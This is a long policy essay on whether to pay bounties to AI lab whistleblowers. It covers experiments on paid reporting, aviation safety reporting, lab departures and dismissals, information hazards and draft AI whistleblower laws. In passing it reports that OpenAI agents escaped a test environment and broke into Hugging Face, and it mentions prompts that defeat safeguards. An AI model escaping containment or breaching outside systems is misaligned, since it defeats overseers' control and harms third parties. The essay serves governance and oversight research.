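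In the field experiment *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked 2,040 employees of Afghanistan's education ministry, at 151 schools, to report confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work. Among employees who were told about the penalties absent colleagues might face, 15% reported somebody when there was no payment, and offering money cut that share by 32%, to about 10%. Money increased reporting when the reports could not hurt anybody. Payment didn't make the reports less accurate.

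The likely explanation is that people dislike being paid to harm a colleague. This weakens the case for a bounty that depends on researchers naming each other, but it is mildly reassuring about trust, because it suggests that many people won't betray a colleague for a modest sum. It also suggests aiming a bounty at the company's false statements and paying it from the company's fine, so that the reporter doesn't have to accuse a colleague.

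Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier, which found that rewards generally make people more likely to report but that the evidence on crowding out is conflicting. The experiments here fit that summary. Money tended to fail when it was small or out of reach, or when a report would hurt a colleague. None of the experiments offered anything like $3 million. A reward that large might overcome the reluctance that Fiorin found, or it might make colleagues much more suspicious.

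Iwasaki argues in *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards* that critics exaggerate how much external rewards discourage internal reports, because a wish to help others leads people to report both inside and outside their companies. That seems plausible for a researcher who mainly wants the model fixed, since her manager can often fix it fastest.

### Aviation's unpaid reports

American aviation encourages people to report mistakes by offering protection instead of money. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can describe errors and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details before it adds a report to its database, and the FAA may not use the report to punish anyone unless it involves an accident or a crime.

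The person who reports also gets limited immunity. If a pilot accidentally descends below her assigned altitude and the FAA learns about it from radar, the agency can still record a violation. But it will generally not fine her or suspend her licence if she filed a report within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. This protection does not cover deliberate violations.

A pilot and her co-pilot have the same reason to file a report, and neither loses anything if the other files too. Colleagues can lose money that way under a bounty that pays only the first person to report, or one that divides a fixed share among everyone who qualifies. The aviation system also has separate bodies for learning from mistakes and punishing them, whereas a bounty paid as a share of the penalty pays nothing unless somebody is punished.

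A similar reporting system for AI labs could collect strange test results, near misses and accounts of agents that escaped a test environment. Researchers might write more candidly if they knew they could not be fired for what they reported. The system would do little about a manager who hides a dangerous result, because immunity for honest mistakes doesn't persuade people to confess to deliberate wrongdoing.

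AI labs might need both confidential internal reporting and whistleblower bounties. If a colleague could collect a bounty by giving a regulator a copy of a researcher's confidential note, the researcher would stop writing notes, so the notes should not qualify. But the regulator would still need access to the original test logs. Otherwise a lab could hide a bad result by putting it in the confidential system.

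### What Kokotajlo and Coxon gave up

People who have warned about AI labs have usually lost money by doing so, or expected to. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Sayidali and colleagues say he risked nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on its agreements.

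Most people would take his warning more seriously because of this. Somebody who didn't believe what he was saying would probably have signed and taken the money. OpenAI later relented, but this doesn't weaken the signal much, because he couldn't have known it would.

His sacrifice is evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in a news article about the employees' open letter of June 2024. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer added, fairly, that confidentiality agreements might explain why the employees said so little, but the public still got few details from a credible witness.

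Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had worked there for four months, and his equity would have started to vest after six, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He said he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which counters a common suspicion that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful.

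Coxon may have given up much less than Kokotajlo did. An engineer at Anthropic's median pay earns roughly $120,000 to $160,000 in equity over six months, though Coxon's own terms could have been quite different. Leaving early removed one financial motive, but he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which might rise if his warning hurt a competitor or fall if it led governments to slow the whole industry.

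A bounty could make such signals harder to interpret. Suppose 50 employees are sincerely worried about their lab and another 50 would exaggerate for money. If speaking out costs $2 million, perhaps 20 of the sincere employees and two of the others do it, so 91% of the warnings are sincere. With a $3 million bounty, perhaps 40 sincere employees and 30 opportunists come forward. The public then hears twice as many sincere warnings, but has less reason to believe each one because only 57% of them all are sincere.

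A larger number of reports is probably better for a regulator. It can check a test log against a public statement, and the log is equally good evidence if the person supplied it for money. Sincerity matters most when a warning can't be checked, as with a prediction about human extinction, but a prediction wouldn't earn a bounty based on penalties. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, so he had no violation to report.

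The harm would therefore fall mainly on people who speak publicly, because listeners might wrongly assume they expected a payment. Speakers could answer that suspicion by giving up any award in advance. Turning down $3 million would be at least as strong a signal as forfeiting $2 million in equity, although someone who reports confidentially can't send that signal to the public.

### The OpenAI dismissals

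OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in early October 2026 is the best recent example of trust breaking down at a lab without a whistleblower bounty. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

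The researchers published their side on 8 October, in social media posts and in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety committees.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was METR's technical contact, so talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes |
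| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He was coordinating an agreement between companies, with the knowledge of board members and executives, and removed sensitive details |

OpenAI disputes this account. It says an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct. The company also said that each of them broke its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). A research leader wrote in a memo to staff,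 "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. The letter says that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so Korbak may have followed the rules as he understood them and still sent something the company had good reason to protect. METR declined to comment.

Koch and his co-authors, who support AI whistleblowers, accused OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly sharing it. That criticism fits Korbak's account much better than Wang's, because the reason Wang says she was given had nothing to do with evaluators.

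Both sides say that safety work depends on trust, but they mean different things. OpenAI said publicly that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", apparently meaning that it must be able to rely on staff to protect its information. Korbak and colleagues mean that researchers must be able to raise concerns and work closely with outside experts without fear. They say that if conduct that was normal last month can now get somebody fired, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed.

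The dispute also shows how suspicion can spread after a leak. On 1 September, the news site The Information had published an article about the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. The three researchers deny they were the source and say the article damaged their work on keeping models' reasoning readable. They also complain of rumours about a board-level memo that nobody had raised with them. If they are telling the truth, colleagues suspected the wrong people, which critics expect to happen under a bounty.

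Neither side has mentioned a reward. An earlier dispute at OpenAI also seems to have involved none, so distrust can arise at a lab without one. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

A bounty could still do harm. If Korbak could have earned $3 million from what METR found, OpenAI might have suspected his motives from the beginning and let him tell METR less. Researchers who already fear that the company will fire them in retaliation could also start to worry that a colleague will report them.

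A well-designed bounty might reduce confusion about whom researchers can tell. It would pay for reports to a named authority under published rules, whereas the three researchers say they were working with outside groups under rules that kept shifting. Nolan quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who knows of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. OpenAI could reduce some of the confusion itself by setting out how employees may work with outside evaluators, as the three researchers asked.

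### Has anyone measured the effect on trust?

Nobody seems to have measured how a bounty affects trust in a research team. The claim that OpenAI's dismissals have made its staff afraid to speak comes from the three people it dismissed. They may well have heard this from former colleagues, but they have not published a survey.

Butler and colleagues tried to measure something similar. Before and after their whistleblowing game, the members of each firm played a second game in groups of three. Each player chose a level of effort between 110 and 170, and earned points equal to the lowest effort in the group minus three-quarters of her own. Each player earned 42.5 points if all three chose 170, and 27.5 if all three chose 110. But a player who chose 170 while somebody else chose 110 lost 17.5 points, so choosing a high number made sense only if she trusted the others to do the same.

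The researchers couldn't tell whether firms cooperated less after an employee reported the manager, because a report took effect in only three of the 103 firms. The average lowest effort fell slightly within firms, from 123.7 to 121.8, but it also fell among members of the public, who had nobody to report. A larger version of the experiment, with more managers who broke the law, could answer the question for strangers in a laboratory.

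The False Claims Act rulings offer only indirect evidence about real workplaces. Larger rewards didn't noticeably reduce the share of whistleblowers who had first reported internally, but an employee who reports fraud to her manager can still hide unfinished results from her colleagues.

AI labs already hold better data. A lab could count how many people can open each safety result, how long staff wait before telling anyone about an unexpected result, and how many incident notes staff write. It could also ask staff anonymously whether they have kept a concern to themselves, and why. OpenAI's figures would ideally include the months before October 2026.

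## AI whistleblower laws and the handling of dangerous technical details

Safety researchers handle dangerous material at work, and a bounty could give them a reason to take it out of the lab. Proof that an AI model is dangerous may include a way around its safeguards, a weapon plan it wrote, or a security weakness that would let somebody steal the model. If a regulator, lawyer or journalist then loses control of the evidence, somebody could use it to cause the harm the researcher was warning about.

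### What makes a safety report hazardous

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the term "information hazard", described several types that apply to AI whistleblowing:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus or the exact prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea. A skilled attacker who learns that a certain approach works may be able to fill in the details.
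- An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards information that is already available. A public warning about one weakness tells attackers which of many to try.

An office can lock up data, but it is much harder to contain an idea once a newspaper has printed it.

Whistleblowing laws mostly deal with trade secrets, which are a different problem from dangerous technical details. A trade secret is valuable to a company because its rivals don't know it. A supplier list can be a trade secret and still be harmless to the public. A prompt that defeats every leading model's safeguards may be dangerous to everyone but have little commercial value. An agency that worried only about competitors might therefore protect the supplier list better than the prompt.

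Many whistleblower reports don't need to include trade secrets or dangerous technical details. Wilson and colleagues point out that the result of a safety process, such as a finding of substantial risk, may not be a trade secret even if the process is. For example, to show that her lab lied, a researcher can say that its model produced workable attack plans in 5 of 100 trials and that the lab reported none. The plans themselves are needed only if the lab disputes that they would work.

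### How a bounty could spread dangerous details

Suppose Ana's report has a 20% chance of earning her $3 million, and attaching the attack plans would raise that to 30%. Attaching them is then worth $300,000 to her on average, while other people would bear most of the harm if the plans leaked. An unpaid whistleblower also wants investigators to believe her, but she has no financial reason to send more plans than it takes to convince them.

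Ana might also copy test logs before deciding whether to report, because her lab could cut off her access as soon as she complained. She might then keep them on a laptop that is easier to hack than the lab's own systems. People do this without a bounty too, because they expect the company to deny everything, but a possible $3 million makes the files more valuable to keep.

The whistleblower might then send the files to several recipients. A lawyer would want to see them before taking her case, and she might approach two or three agencies because she couldn't tell which would win a penalty. If each recipient had an independent 2% chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak would be 2% with one recipient and about 11% with six.

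Wilson and colleagues know of few whistleblowers who have harmed a company by revealing its trade secrets. Where it has happened, they say, the secret was part of the wrongdoing, as at Theranos, where three whistleblowers showed that the company's blood-testing technology did not work. This is only mildly reassuring about AI, because an attacker could not use a blood test that doesn't work, and the known cases exclude any leak that was never traced to its source.

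### Could payment keep details out of the press?

Supporters of bounties can reply that some employees will take their evidence to journalists anyway, and that paying only for confidential reports to a designated office would draw those employees to the office instead. This argument is plausible, but it depends on how well the office protects the information it receives.

Suppose ten employees have evidence containing dangerous details, and each report to the press has a 10% chance of releasing those details. Without a bounty, two employees go to the press, one goes to the office and seven stay silent. With a bounty, one goes to the press, six go to the office and three stay silent.

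| Chance that the office leaks a report | Average number of leaks without a bounty | Average number of leaks with a bounty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 2% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The office hears from five more people in every case, but if it leaks 5% of reports, the bounty raises the average number of leaks by 60%.

There is little evidence about what employees would do. In an anonymous survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, one AI employee thought going to journalists might work best for an urgent concern, but would have preferred "more direct and structured channels if they existed". This is one person's answer, and it supports building a channel more than paying people to use it.

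A bounty alone doesn't keep a whistleblower away from the press. Kim Gwang-ho, the Hyundai engineer who won the US car safety bounty, went to the media as well as the regulator. An AI bounty could make claimants forfeit the award if they publish dangerous technical details, but the condition should cover only those details. If it also stopped claimants from criticising their lab, it would resemble the non-disparagement agreements that OpenAI had to abandon.

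### Where AI employees can report

California has a law for AI whistleblowers, Congress is considering one, and the European Union has a reporting tool. None of them pays.

| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU AI Office's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people may report | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | Substantial and specific dangers, violations of federal law, and security lapses that could let somebody steal advanced AI | Suspected violations of the EU's AI Act |
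| Who may receive a report | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, and people in the company who can act on it | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and people in the company who can act on it | The AI Office |
| How it handles secrets | Exempts the reports from public records requests | No specific rule | Encrypted reports, which can be anonymous |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Not passed | Open since November 2025 |
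| Does it pay? | No | No | No |

### California's SB 53

SB 53's special protections cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe her company has violated the law or that its activities pose a catastrophic danger. Ganz and Koch describe the threshold for such a danger as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must also take one of the forms the law lists, a restriction they would remove.

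The researcher in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case might not meet that threshold. She fears cyberattacks that would do tens of millions of dollars of damage, far less than $1 billion. But they would also cripple critical infrastructure, which could kill many people. She would more likely be protected if she reported that her company had lied about the test, because SB 53 prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk. An older California law also protects employees who report a violation of any law to the government or inside the company, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*.

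A high threshold may encourage people to send hazardous material. If Ana must show that she had good reason to fear 50 deaths, she may want to attach the model's most alarming output.

The exemption from public records requests prevents a journalist from getting Ana's report by asking the state for it, but a hacker or a careless official could still expose it. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, which is often the safest place for dangerous details because the lab already has them. This is a good reason to report internally, unless the people who receive the report are hiding the danger.

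A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would restrict state AI laws for three years and includes its own whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It is unclear how much of SB 53 would survive. The bill's sponsors asked for comments in June before formally introducing it, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

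### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to the government or inside their company. A lab that fired a worker for a protected report would have to reinstate them, pay double their lost wages with interest, and cover their legal costs. It could not use a nondisclosure agreement to take these rights away.

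The bill protects reports that a company failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger", even if the company broke no law. It doesn't protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. Bullock and Arnold think it probably doesn't cover highly speculative fears about the future either.

The bill also protects reports about any lapse that could let somebody steal advanced AI. These reports are especially hazardous because a thief could use them to learn how to take a model. Yet the bill has no rules on how recipients should store reports or who may read them. Ana could send hers to any of the more than 500 members of Congress, and a congressional source has already given the Washington Post a whistleblower letter about OpenAI.

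Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, recommend removing the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that, with those words in place, a whistleblower would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the lab's response, and the lab could point to any cosmetic measure in its defence. Removing them would also help with information hazards, because an employee who has to prove less can send fewer internal documents.

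Ana could lose her protection by copying those documents, because the bill covers only a "lawful act" of providing information. A lab could argue that it fired her for taking files illegally, not for reporting a danger. Such disputes can become bitter, as when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, allegedly over sensitive information. A clear rule on what employees may copy would help both employees and labs.

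LawAI suggests that Congress could also limit the spread of secrets by protecting reports of danger only if employees make them to a designated office or hotline that can handle sensitive information securely. It warns that protecting public disclosure too broadly could help criminals or foreign governments reproduce dangerous capabilities. But with only one office, an employee would have nowhere else to go if it ignored her. Congress could reduce that risk by letting her take a summary, without the dangerous details, to a congressional committee.

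A House draft of the annual defence bill would create a central Defense Department programme to collect reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with some protection for people who make them, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley. The department has many staff with security clearances, but the proposal covers the department's own use of AI and would not obviously help an employee worried about a commercial launch.

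The whistleblower bill has moved slowly. The U.S. Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions in May 2025, and the tracking website Bill Sponsor listed no votes on it a year later. In June 2026 Senators Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment the whistleblower bill's best chance of reaching a vote. They say this version adds contractors, although the original bill already covered them. It is unclear whether the Senate accepted the amendment.

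### The EU AI Office's tool

The AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models for the European Commission, opened its reporting tool in November 2025. Gitau and colleagues describe it as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialising in AI. People can report anonymously and still answer follow-up questions, so a careful employee can start with a short account and add details if the office needs them.

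The tool opened before legal protections for its users took effect. The EU's general whistleblowing directive was due to cover violations of the AI Act from August 2026. It requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months, according to Ganz and Koch. Three months is reasonable for a complicated case, but a lab could launch a model long before then.

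The directive also protects some people who go public, for example when a danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act. This gives European employees a last resort that American law generally lacks, but makes it more important to separate a warning from details that would help an attacker.

### Immunity for disclosing trade secrets

In the US, an employee who wrongfully reveals a trade secret can face a lawsuit or criminal charges. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given her immunity if she reveals it in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". Wilson and colleagues add that she can also include the secret in a court filing under seal.

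This immunity fits a report of false safety claims quite well. It fits other AI reports less well:

- If a lab truthfully says that its model is dangerous and launches it anyway, there may be no violation of law to report. Ana could then be safe from retaliation under the proposed federal bill but still face a lawsuit over a trade secret in her report.
- The EU AI Office is not a federal, state or local authority in the US. An American employee who sent it a trade secret might have no immunity.
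- A private evaluator or a journalist is neither an official nor a lawyer.
- The immunity is for disclosing a secret. It is less clear that it covers copying files and keeping them at home for months.

A lab might also argue that an employee who hoped for a bounty did not act "solely" to report a violation. The argument seems weak, because people can be paid for reporting and still intend only to report. A short clause in a bounty law could settle the question.

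Wilson and colleagues want Congress to extend the immunity to information about significant risks to public welfare. Without that change, any bounty for warnings about lawful but dangerous conduct would invite employees to send evidence that their company could sue them for revealing.

The immunity also doesn't keep the information secure. Ana may be free to send a dangerous file to a local official who has no secure computer and no idea what it contains. A federal rule on highly hazardous chemicals, which Wilson and colleagues point to, handles secrets better. It makes employers share trade secrets with people who investigate incidents or audit safety, but lets employers require confidentiality agreements. Because the rule covers information that the employer itself hands over, it is a useful model for sharing secrets with inspectors, but not for a whistleblower acting without her company's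 knowledge.

### Asking an expert without revealing secrets

An employee who isn't sure what she has seen may not need to send anyone a document. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that Koch founded, runs a service called Third Opinion for people at leading AI companies. An employee asks a question anonymously, without including confidential information. She and the service then choose independent experts, who answer through a secure platform.

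Ana might ask whether a company could reasonably exclude 5 successes in 100 trials because of a faulty test, and what kind of fault would justify it. She wouldn't have to name her lab or describe the attacks. If the experts said such exclusions were normal, she might drop a weak complaint before it reached a regulator. If they said that nothing could justify them, she would know which records mattered and could avoid copying the rest.

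Experts who don't know how the lab ran the test may miss the detail that explains the result, and Ana may not know to include it in her question. A small lab might also recognise one of its own tests in a very specific question. The service is therefore better for deciding whether to report than for proving a case.

Psst.org, another nonprofit, lets people deposit pieces of information and looks for patterns across them. Wilson and colleagues, two of whom work there, say that Boeing's whistleblowers didn't know about each other and so couldn't give a full account of its safety problems. Matching such reports could help AI employees who have each seen one suspicious result. But a collection of dangerous details from several labs would attract thieves, so such a service should match people using summaries of their reports instead.

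### What the AI Whistleblower Initiative recommends

Ganz and Koch do not mention bounties in their July 2026 guide to good law, which is not evidence that they oppose them. They advise against protecting public disclosure in the US, and the only reason they give is that it would be "unprecedented in the US". They acknowledge that international best practice protects public disclosure when a danger is urgent or wrongdoing persists.

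The same month, they joined Gitau and Sayidali in asking Congress to protect it after all. Gitau and colleagues also call this unprecedented, but argue that AI is unusually risky and that the law should reflect it. They would protect an employee who goes public in any of three situations:

- She has already reported internally or externally and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time.
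- She reasonably believes that the danger is imminent and serious.
- She reasonably believes that the other channels would be useless, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

The proposed AI whistleblower laws would not protect disclosures of classified information, but a prompt that defeats a commercial model's safeguards is unlikely to be classified. An employee who published such a prompt, believing the danger was imminent, might therefore have legal protection. Congress could fix this by protecting the employee's warning but not technical details that would materially help an attacker.

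Neither document recommends a bounty, but both propose payments that could be larger than one. Ganz and Koch propose fines for retaliation that scale with a company's revenue and ideally go to the person harmed. Gitau and colleagues suggest a fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation. At a company with revenue of $5 billion, that could reach $50 million, about twice Kim's award. They also suggest giving a whistleblower early access to equity she would otherwise have had to stay to earn, and compare this incentive to report with the SEC's bounty.

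These payments would depend on how the company treated the whistleblower, so she would gain nothing by sending extra evidence of the danger. This gives them an advantage over a bounty in limiting information hazards. But the payments would offer much less to an employee whose company did not retaliate, or who worried more about long-term damage to her career than about being fired.

### A staged report

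An office could pay bounties without collecting much dangerous material if employees sent only a summary at first. For Ana's report, this could work as follows:

1. Ana files a summary that states the type of danger, how often it appeared, what the lab told the public, and where the lab keeps the test log. She leaves out prompts, attack plans and security details.
2. A reviewer decides whether the claim would matter if it were true, and asks her questions through a secure inbox.
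3. The office orders the lab to preserve the log and hand over the parts needed to check the claim. If Ana says the lab lied about the number of successes, dates and totals may be enough.
4. If the dispute depends on the dangerous content, the office requests the smallest useful sample. Two or three reviewers with security clearances and the right expertise read it on a computer with no internet connection.
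5. The office records who saw the sample and destroys its copy when neither investigators nor a court need it any longer.

If 50 employees report in a year and the office needs dangerous samples in only five cases, the samples in the other 45 cases stay in the labs.

The main drawback is that a summary is easier to write than a full report, so this system could attract more weak claims. Software companies avoid that problem by asking for a working demonstration of a flaw, but an AI safety office should not want to receive one. Instead, it could require details that are easy to check, such as the name and date of the test. An outsider who had guessed that a lab was hiding something would struggle to provide them.

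A lab might also destroy or alter the log after learning about the complaint. Ana could guard against this without copying the file by sending the office the log's digital fingerprint. This is a code of perhaps 64 characters that a standard program calculates from the log. Changing even one character of the log would produce a different code, and nobody could reconstruct the log from the code. If the fingerprint of the lab's version matched Ana's, investigators would know that the lab had not changed the file since she recorded the fingerprint. The lab would have to explain a mismatch, though a mismatch alone would not prove a cover-up.

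The system depends on the office having the power to demand records quickly. Without that power, Ana's own copy may be the only evidence, and telling her not to make one would protect a dishonest lab. The office would also need reviewers who understand both AI and the danger in question. Few people with a security clearance know both language models and virology well, for example.

Finally, the bounty rules would have to reward restraint. The office should use the date of Ana's summary to place her ahead of later claimants, so that she doesn't rush to send everything at once. It should base her award on how important and accurate her claim proved, and give her no extra credit for dangerous material that nobody requested.
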